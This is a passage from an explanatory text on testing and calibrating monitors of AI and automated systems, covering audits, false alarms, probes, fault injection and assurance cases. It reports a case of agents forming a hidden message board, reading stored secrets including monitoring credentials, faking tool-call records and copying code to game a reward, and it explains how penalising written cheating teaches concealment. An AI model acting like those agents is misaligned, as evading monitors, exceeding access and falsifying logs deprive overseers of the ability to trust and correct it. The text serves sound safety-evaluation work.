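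OpenAI also had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it had focused them on internal coding work rather than on research runs like these. It says the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, so it is weaker evidence that the monitors would catch a different kind of incident in the future.

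### After a model update

A measurement set can also become worse without anyone changing it. Take the earlier two-activation probe, which calculates the score −1 + 2z₁ − z₂ and converts it to a probability of harm. Suppose an update swaps the roles of the two activations, and the weights in later layers change to match. The model writes exactly the same text as before, but the probe's results are now reversed:

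| Text | Activations before | Probability of harm | Activations after | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1.5, 0.5) | 82% | (0.5, 1.5) | 18% |
| Harmless | (0.5, 1) | 27% | (1, 0.5) | 62% |

Real updates aren't usually this neat, and a probe may still work after a small one. But an operator who sees fewer alarms after an update can't tell from the alarms alone whether the model has improved or the probe has stopped working. The remedy is to save the labelled texts, run them through every new version, and retrain the probe if it no longer ranks them correctly.

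Old test cases can't show whether the monitor will detect new behaviour. When the agents set up their board on 8 July, they stored messages in a different form from the one they had used before the repair. A monitor built to find the old form could have passed all its saved tests and still missed the new board.

Tracking only a total can also miss a change in the kinds of events being counted. OpenAI looked back at one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, rose sharply.

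### Measurements used as training targets

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of every 10,000 training runs and mentions it in its written reasoning in 90 of those 100. Developers then add a penalty whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. The model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it, and training reinforces both because the penalty depends only on the text.

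After training, the model might cheat in 60 runs and mention it in six of them. Alarms would then have fallen by 93% but cheating by only 40%, and undetected cases would have risen from 10 to 54. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target.

OpenAI found a related problem in the scores it used for training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour. The score was meant to measure programming ability, but the agent could also earn it by copying.

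Agents can also interfere with a measurement if they expect to be scored on it. METR found that at least 20% of the agents it studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their actions because they believed an automated scorer would read those records. They seemed uninterested in altering their written reasoning. METR isn't sure why, but suggests it may be because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning.

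Some of the agents succeeded. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the record showed one command but the agent had run another. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique, though it says it could have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two accounts refer to different logs or different attempts. Either way, tool calls are a dependable measurement only if the agent can't change the record. The operator of the invoice agent should keep that record on a separate system, such as the mail server.

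Choosing between models by a measurement can make it less reliable, even if developers never train on it. If they build 20 versions of a model and release the one with the fewest alarms, they may be choosing the version that is best at avoiding alarms rather than the one with the fewest problems. They should therefore keep at least one measurement out of both training and selection. If the measurements they use improve and the one they kept out doesn't, the model itself may not have improved.

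### Injecting faults

The most direct way to test a monitor is *fault injection*, which means creating a problem on purpose and checking whether the monitor detects it. For the delivery robot, a tester could cover the camera, delete a box from the world model or fit a worn brake. At Three Mile Island, a test with the valve held open after the closing signal would have shown that the light was unreliable.

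For a language-model agent, a tester could plant an instruction in a mailbox that contains no real data. To test for group behaviour, the tester needs several agents and a harmless way for them to leave each other messages, because a single agent could never produce a message board. OpenAI says it is adding automated programs that regularly test whether its controls work.

If a monitor catches 45 of 50 injected faults, its measured detection rate is 90%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 78% to 97%. These figures also apply only to faults like the injected ones. Testers can inject only faults they think of, and the injected faults may be easier to detect than real ones.

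Sometimes a known case provides the same kind of test. METR used a language model to search the transcripts for faked tool calls, and it flagged 96. The investigators already knew about tampering by the agent that had founded the message board, but the model missed it, so they concluded that the true number was probably somewhat higher.

### Readings that should agree

An operator can also compare two measurements that ought to match. The robot's speed should fall by 1 metre per second for every second of braking. If each speed reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 metres per second, the measured fall can be wrong by up to 0.2:

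| Braking time | Healthy brake (1 m/s²) | Worn brake (0.7 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.8–1.2 m/s | 0.5–0.9 m/s |
| 2 seconds | 1.8–2.2 m/s | 1.2–1.6 m/s |

The ranges overlap after one second, so a fall of 0.85 metres per second could come from either brake, but after two seconds they are separate and any fall of less than 1.8 metres per second reveals a fault. The same comparison would have been right at Three Mile Island, where the light indicated a closed valve while other readings pointed to a leak.

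METR used a similar comparison to find out how complete its records were. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had small gaps, so they covered only a little over 90% of it.

Comparing two monitors that work in different ways can also give an estimate of how many problems both missed. Suppose one finds 40 problems, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second monitor found 60% of the first one's problems. If it also found 60% of all problems, there are 50 in total. The two lists contain 46 different problems, so about four are missing from both. The number missed will be higher if the same problems are difficult for both monitors, just as the camera and lidar in the earlier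 driving test both missed the deer.

The records also need to be out of the system's reach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including sensor credentials for its security monitoring tool. They did this on 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy of the message board that METR studied. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had altered the board in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

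### Random audits

An operator can look for unanticipated problems by choosing some runs at random, recording them much more fully than usual, and having someone examine them carefully. The operator has to choose the runs before they begin, or save enough to replay them. Searching for known signs of trouble can't replace this random sampling. For example, METR's first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the intrusion, so it couldn't show how common other behaviour was.

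Suppose a fraction p of the runs that raise no alarm contain a problem. If an audit always finds a problem when there is one, the chance that n random audits find nothing is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1%, the chance of 300 clean audits is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. An operator who finds nothing in 300 audits can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate of missed problems is at most about 1%. A quick approximation for this limit is 3/n:

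| Audits with no missed problem | Upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 audits does find a problem, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

Even with an upper limit of 1% on the rate of missed problems, a service with a million runs a day could still miss 10,000 problems daily. Showing that a problem occurs in fewer than one run in a million would take about three million clean audits, so for rare disasters an operator has to rely on controls that block the harmful action.

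The calculation also assumes that audits catch every problem. If they catch only half, 300 clean audits give a limit of 2%, and if they can't catch any, they give no limit. To estimate the share caught, an operator can add runs with injected faults to the audits without telling the reviewers, then divide the original limit by the share of those faults the reviewers find.

Storing the data is affordable. A 14,000-token run of the 80-layer model described earlier produces about 18 GB of activations, so 300 runs would take up 5.5 TB. Reviewing the data is harder. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read its transcripts, which often contained millions of tokens each. It spent roughly $400,000 in API credits on an investigation that covered about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. The agents still made mistakes, and one missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart.

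Random audits might have revealed the message board early. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. If the total was 50,000, the 1,200 on the board were 2.4% of them, and a random sample of 300 transcripts would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of missing them all. But the reviewers would also have had to recognise that what they saw was serious, and the staff who learned of a board on 27 June let the run continue.

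The result covers only the runs the operator sampled from. Three hundred clean audits of one test don't put a limit on the rate of problems in another, and audits of an old model don't count towards the limit for a new one. At ten audits a day, 300 audits take a month. An operator who updates the model every two weeks will have only 140 audits of each version, which can't bring the limit below about 2.1%.

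## When measurements justify trust

Audits and injected faults show how well a monitor works, but people still have to decide how far to rely on it, and they can get this wrong even when the test results are good.

### Trust that matches the system

*Trust in automation*, a 2004 research review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you have something to lose. Reliance is what people do. A technician might trust a delivery robot's monitor but not rely on it, because they are too busy to switch it on. Trust and reliance both differ from trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine.

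*Calibrated trust* matches what the system can do in a given situation. People who trust a system too much rely on it when they shouldn't. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* didn't step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. People can also trust a system too little and reject it when it could have helped them, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

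Trust can be right on average but badly calibrated for particular situations. Suppose the robot stops for 99.9% of boxes on dry floors but only 90% on wet floors, and a tenth of the boxes are on wet floors. It then stops for 98.9% of boxes overall. Someone who expects it to stop 99% of the time is about right overall but trusts it far too much on wet floors. Lee and See call the missing quality *specificity*, meaning that trust varies with the situation and the part of the system involved. A light that shows when the floor is wet would help this person more than a more precise average.

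Lee and See also describe three kinds of information that people base trust on: what a system has done, how it works and what its designers built it for. Trust based on only one of these can be fragile. Someone who knows only the robot's record of stops may lose all confidence in it after one collision. If they also know that the designers built it for indoor corridors and that the collision happened outside, they have a reason to keep using it indoors.

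### False alarms over repeated steps

People need the false-alarm rate for the unit they respond to, which is usually a whole task. Suppose a monitor checks an agent at every step and has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless task of n steps is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. Gao gives these values:

| Steps in the task | Chance of a false alarm |
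|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 22.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% |
| 20 | 64.2% |

If false alarms are independent across steps, the monitor needs a false alarm rate of about 0.5% per step to keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%. If they aren't independent, a rate of 5% per step could produce a task rate anywhere from 5%, if the false alarms always occur in the same tasks, to 50%, if no task ever has more than one. Developers therefore have to measure the false alarm rate on whole tasks.

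Some recent monitors offer guarantees that cover a whole run. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each moment of a robot's run, so that the chance of any alarm during a successful run stays below a chosen limit. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) gives a similar guarantee for repeated safety checks, and the alarm rates in its simulations of two systems were consistent with that guarantee.

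*CURA* (2026) describes a monitor for agents that operate a computer. It keeps a running total of warning signs and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. The results show how much detection a strict limit can cost:

| Limit on false alarms | False alarms in replay | Failures caught | Median steps left after the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 42 |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 31 |
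| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 19 |

The false-alarm rates come from replaying the same successful runs that set the thresholds, so they aren't an independent test. The strictest threshold leaves the most steps remaining after an alarm, probably because it catches mainly runs that go badly wrong early.

### How many harmless cases a threshold needs

A developer can set a threshold by scoring m independent harmless tasks and using the highest score. The true false-alarm rate will be above 5% only if none of the m tasks came from the top 5% of harmless scores, which has probability 0.95ᵐ. That probability is 5.1% for 58 tasks and 4.8% for 59, so certifying a 5% false-alarm rate with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent harmless tasks. At the same confidence, a 1% rate takes 299 tasks and a 0.1% rate takes 2,995.

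Fifty-nine steps from one task don't meet this requirement because they aren't independent. In one of Gao's tests, ten attempts at the same task count as one case.

With more harmless cases, the developer can use a lower threshold and may detect more. The threshold can be the second-highest score with 100 cases, and the twelfth-highest with 372. In a test with a web-browsing agent, Gao had only 23 harmless cases for setting the threshold, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. The monitor's AUROC was 0.87, but it had no valid threshold and so never raised an alarm. A developer could have truthfully reported a false-alarm rate of zero, but that would have been misleading.

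A certified false-alarm rate also doesn't show that the monitor detects anything. In Gao's test with planted instructions, a monitor that averaged the model's activations had an AUROC of 0.92 on individual attempts. At the threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

A monitor can have a high AUROC and still catch no unsafe runs when false alarms are limited. Suppose that out of 100 harmless runs, 92 score 1 and eight score 3, while every unsafe run scores 2. A random unsafe run outranks a random harmless one 92% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.92. But any threshold low enough to catch an unsafe run also flags at least 8% of harmless runs, so if the false alarm limit is 5%, the monitor can't catch any unsafe runs.

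Gao had required at least 40 unsafe cases before running the test but had only 38, and so labels the result as having insufficient support. The test of the monitor was also a secondary analysis, on one model and one kind of attack. Still, if the 38 cases were independent and representative, the formula for clean audits gives a 95% upper limit of about 7.6% on the detection rate. A larger sample might have shown that the monitor caught a few attacks, but probably not that it caught most of them.

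Thresholds can also fail on new data. In the same test, thresholds meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% with one monitor and 20.0% with another. Gao calculates that a rate of at least 18.7% would have had about a 0.2% chance if the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution. For robots, the guarantee in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* similarly requires new runs to be statistically interchangeable with the calibration runs, which is only approximately true when the robot gets an unfamiliar task.

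A monitor can adjust its own threshold to keep the false-alarm rate on target, but *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that this adjustment can hide a slow fault. Suppose the delivery robot's monitor raises an alarm when a stop is weaker than 99% of recent stops. If the brake wears gradually, each stop is only slightly weaker than the ones before it, so the alarm rate stays close to 1%. The braking rate could fall from 1 to 0.7 metres per second squared, which would add almost a metre to the stopping distance when the robot is travelling at 2 metres per second. An alarm set at a fixed minimum braking rate would catch this.

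### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if real problems are rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 is unsafe, and a monitor catches 90% of unsafe tasks but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 tasks, it raises 90 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are correct.

Acting on every alarm can be worthwhile, even though an operator who has dealt with a few hundred of them might reasonably start to ignore them. There are about 55 false alarms for every correct one, so acting on all of them makes sense if preventing the harm is worth more than 55 unnecessary interruptions. That is probably true of holding an email for a few seconds to protect a customer database, but probably not of shutting down the whole service.

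*RESCUE* (2026) makes this kind of calculation for AI models that control robots. It counts the steps needed per completed task and asks whether acting on the alarms reduces that number. One monitor raises an alarm when a robot hasn't made progress for some time:

| Robot-control model | Failures caught | Break-even false-alarm rate | Actual false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.9% | 1.01% | 7.25% |
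| π0.5 | 51.9% | 0.45% | 7.04% |

With OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor caught most failures, but not until step 133 of 220 on average. A correct alarm therefore saved at most about 87 steps, too few to make up for the successful runs that false alarms interrupted. If failures also damaged equipment, the break-even rate would be higher and the same alarms might be worth acting on.

### What people do with explanations

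Designers often add explanations to help people decide when to rely on a system. In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory and elsewhere proposed a model that divides such information into three levels:

1. what the machine is doing and what it plans to do;
2. why it chose that plan;
3. what it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

The delivery robot's display might show "braking" at the first level, "box ahead" at the second, and "will stop 0.9 metres from the box" at the third.

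*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments based on the model. In one, people watched for threats in a simulated environment while monitoring a robot that carried supplies. When the display included the robot's predictions, they understood its reasoning better and trusted it more. Differences between displays accounted for about 6% of the variation in comprehension and about 10% in reported trust. Also displaying the robot's uncertainty brought no further benefit.

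In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado and colleagues tested college students who managed several uncrewed vehicles with an automated planner that recommended two plans for each mission. The students were best at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had all three levels of information, and they didn't take any longer. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues published a replication in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). Performance was again best with the most information, but people took significantly longer to respond.

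In the first RoboLeader convoy experiment, by contrast, people did best when the program gave a reason without saying how old it was. According to the 2018 review, which credits the experiment to Wright and colleagues, people also reported less trust with this version than with either of the others. A designer who measured only trust would have picked one of the two displays with which people did worse.

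In a second experiment, people also had information about both routes. Giving reasons then seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than it helped anyone else. The reviewers suggest that the age of a report may have been hard to interpret, so the problem could have been that item rather than the amount of information.

Later reviews are also mixed. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* cites reviews and meta-analyses in which greater transparency was associated with more accurate use of automation, without slower decisions or higher perceived workload. According to its title, information about the automation's confidence didn't have the same benefit. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* also reports that transparency usually helps, but that some studies found no benefit and others found that it made people too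 ready to agree with the automation. Rajabiyazdi's meta-analysis of ten studies could not establish that transparency improves performance on average.

These findings are compatible if the effect depends heavily on the task and the display. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), a meta-analysis of the wider research on AI, also cautions that explanations raise trust only in some contexts. But higher trust isn't necessarily an improvement. To test whether trust is well calibrated, researchers have to include cases where the machine is wrong and see whether people reject its advice.

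### Visible internals and missed errors

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple statistical model. Some could see the model's formula, while others saw only its prediction. The model used either two or eight features of each apartment, but both versions made the same prediction for almost every apartment, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from the presentation.

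People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its ordinary predictions no more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's output.

The researchers also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model adds $350,000 for each bathroom without considering the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The last column shows roughly how much of the variation in corrections was due to seeing the formula, calculated from the reported test statistics:

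| Experiment | Participants | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New York prices | 1,250 | 0.9% |
| 2. Prices a tenth as high | 750 | 2.8% |
| 3. People estimated the price before seeing the model | 1,000 | 0.0% |
| 4. No warning about unusual apartments | 397 | 3.3% |
| 4. Warning about unusual apartments | 403 | 0.0% |

The effect was small, and it disappeared when people made their own estimate first or received a warning. The researchers think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself. They suggest warning people about unusual cases and hiding a model's internals until someone asks for them. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* addresses whether operators should choose what information they see.

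The participants were members of the public working on a single task, so trained operators might behave differently. But the warning is easy to copy. The delivery robot's display could show "wet floor: stopping distance untested" instead of listing every world-model entry. The monitor would need a measurement that detects wet floors, and someone would have to know which conditions the tests covered.

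### Building an assurance case

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that a system is dependable enough for a stated use. It divides the overall claim into smaller ones and connects each to evidence and to the assumptions that make the evidence relevant.

Suppose a company claims that its invoice agent sends out customer data without being stopped in fewer than one task in 1,000. The case might look like this:

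| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to send customer data in at most 1% of tasks | 300 random audits found no attempt | Reviewers recognise every attempt |
| The monitor misses at most 22% of attempts | It caught 45 of 50 injected attempts | Real attempts are no harder to detect |
| An alarm stops the email | Every alarm in testing did so | All email goes through the monitored server |

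If all three claims hold, at most 1% × 22% = 0.22% of tasks end with an unstopped email, or about one in 450. The evidence is encouraging but doesn't support the company's claim of one in 1,000. About 660 clean audits would support it if the other figures stayed the same.

The first limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low and the second up to 2.5%, so the chance that both hold is at least 92.5% if the assumptions are true. More audits wouldn't help if the agent could send email through a server that nobody monitors.

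The table also shows what to recheck when something changes. After a model update, the company would need new audits and injected attempts, but it might not have to test the mail server again. If it changed mail providers, it would need new evidence for the third claim.

Developers can easily use evidence for a weak claim to support a stronger one. Gao separates three claims about a probe: that the activations contain usable information, that they improve predictions beyond what the text provides, and that the alarms work at the stated error rates. None of the four monitoring tasks in that study supported the third claim, even though AUROC on individual cases or attempts was between 0.87 and 0.96.

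A company can also start with a narrower claim. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020) recommends treating systems that are hard to certify like medical residents. Testers first approve the least risky ability for use under supervision. While the system does that work, it records what it would have done with riskier abilities, and testers use those records to decide whether to allow more. The invoice agent could begin by drafting payments for a person to approve. But its drafts wouldn't show how it behaves when nobody checks them, so the company would still have to test that separately.

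### Operators, investigators and regulators

Different people need different evidence about the same system:

| Person | Question | Time available | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Should I step in now? | Seconds | An alarm, its main reason, and whether conditions are unusual |
| Investigator | What went wrong in this run? | Weeks | Inputs, software versions and internal states, in order |
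| Regulator | Is the system safe enough to allow? | Months | Error rates, the number of tests, and the assumptions behind them |

Operators, investigators and regulators need different measurements. An operator with 0.6 seconds to stop the robot has no time to read an investigator's log. The operator's alarm is of little use to an investigator because several faults can trigger it. A regulator needs data on many runs, including those without incidents, to calculate an error rate. Required recorders mainly serve investigators, so a regulator can't assume they collect this data.

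Regulators and outside testers also need enough access to check the evidence. Porter and colleagues report that restrictions on proprietary software have turned several otherwise transparent systems into black boxes for testers. They recommend that the Department of Defense obtain rights to the decision software and the data it generates.

### Full and selective disclosure

The case for disclosing more is that people can't calibrate their trust to facts they don't have. The vehicle planner experiments support this, since people used the planner's advice more accurately when they could see its reasons and predictions. Disclosure also lets outsiders find errors the developer missed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the apartment model's visible formula to work out which apartments would make it fail.

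Every operator's display must omit most of the system's state, and whoever chooses what to include can mislead operators without stating anything false. A developer can mislead a regulator in the same way by selecting which test results to publish. Suppose an agent has a problem in 5% of its runs, and its developer runs 20 separate batches of 30 audits. Each batch has about a 21% chance of finding nothing, so about four batches will probably be clean. If the developer publishes only those four, readers will see 120 clean audits and calculate that the problem rate is at most 2.5%, half the true rate.

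Publishing everything would correct this for a regulator with time to read it, but would give an operator too much data to use. A regulator can instead require developers to register each test in advance and report every result, including those from abandoned tests. Gao fixed the thresholds before the final test with planted instructions and reported the results even though they were poor. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, several of which proved wrong.

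The choice of what to display to operators needs its own test. Testers can give trained operators a mix of normal runs and injected faults, then compare displays by how often operators step in when needed and leave the system alone otherwise. Testers should also record how long operators take, since a display that improves decisions but adds a second to each one would be useless for stopping the delivery robot. Operators' ratings of their trust in the system can be a useful addition, but the RoboLeader results are a good reason not to choose a display by them.
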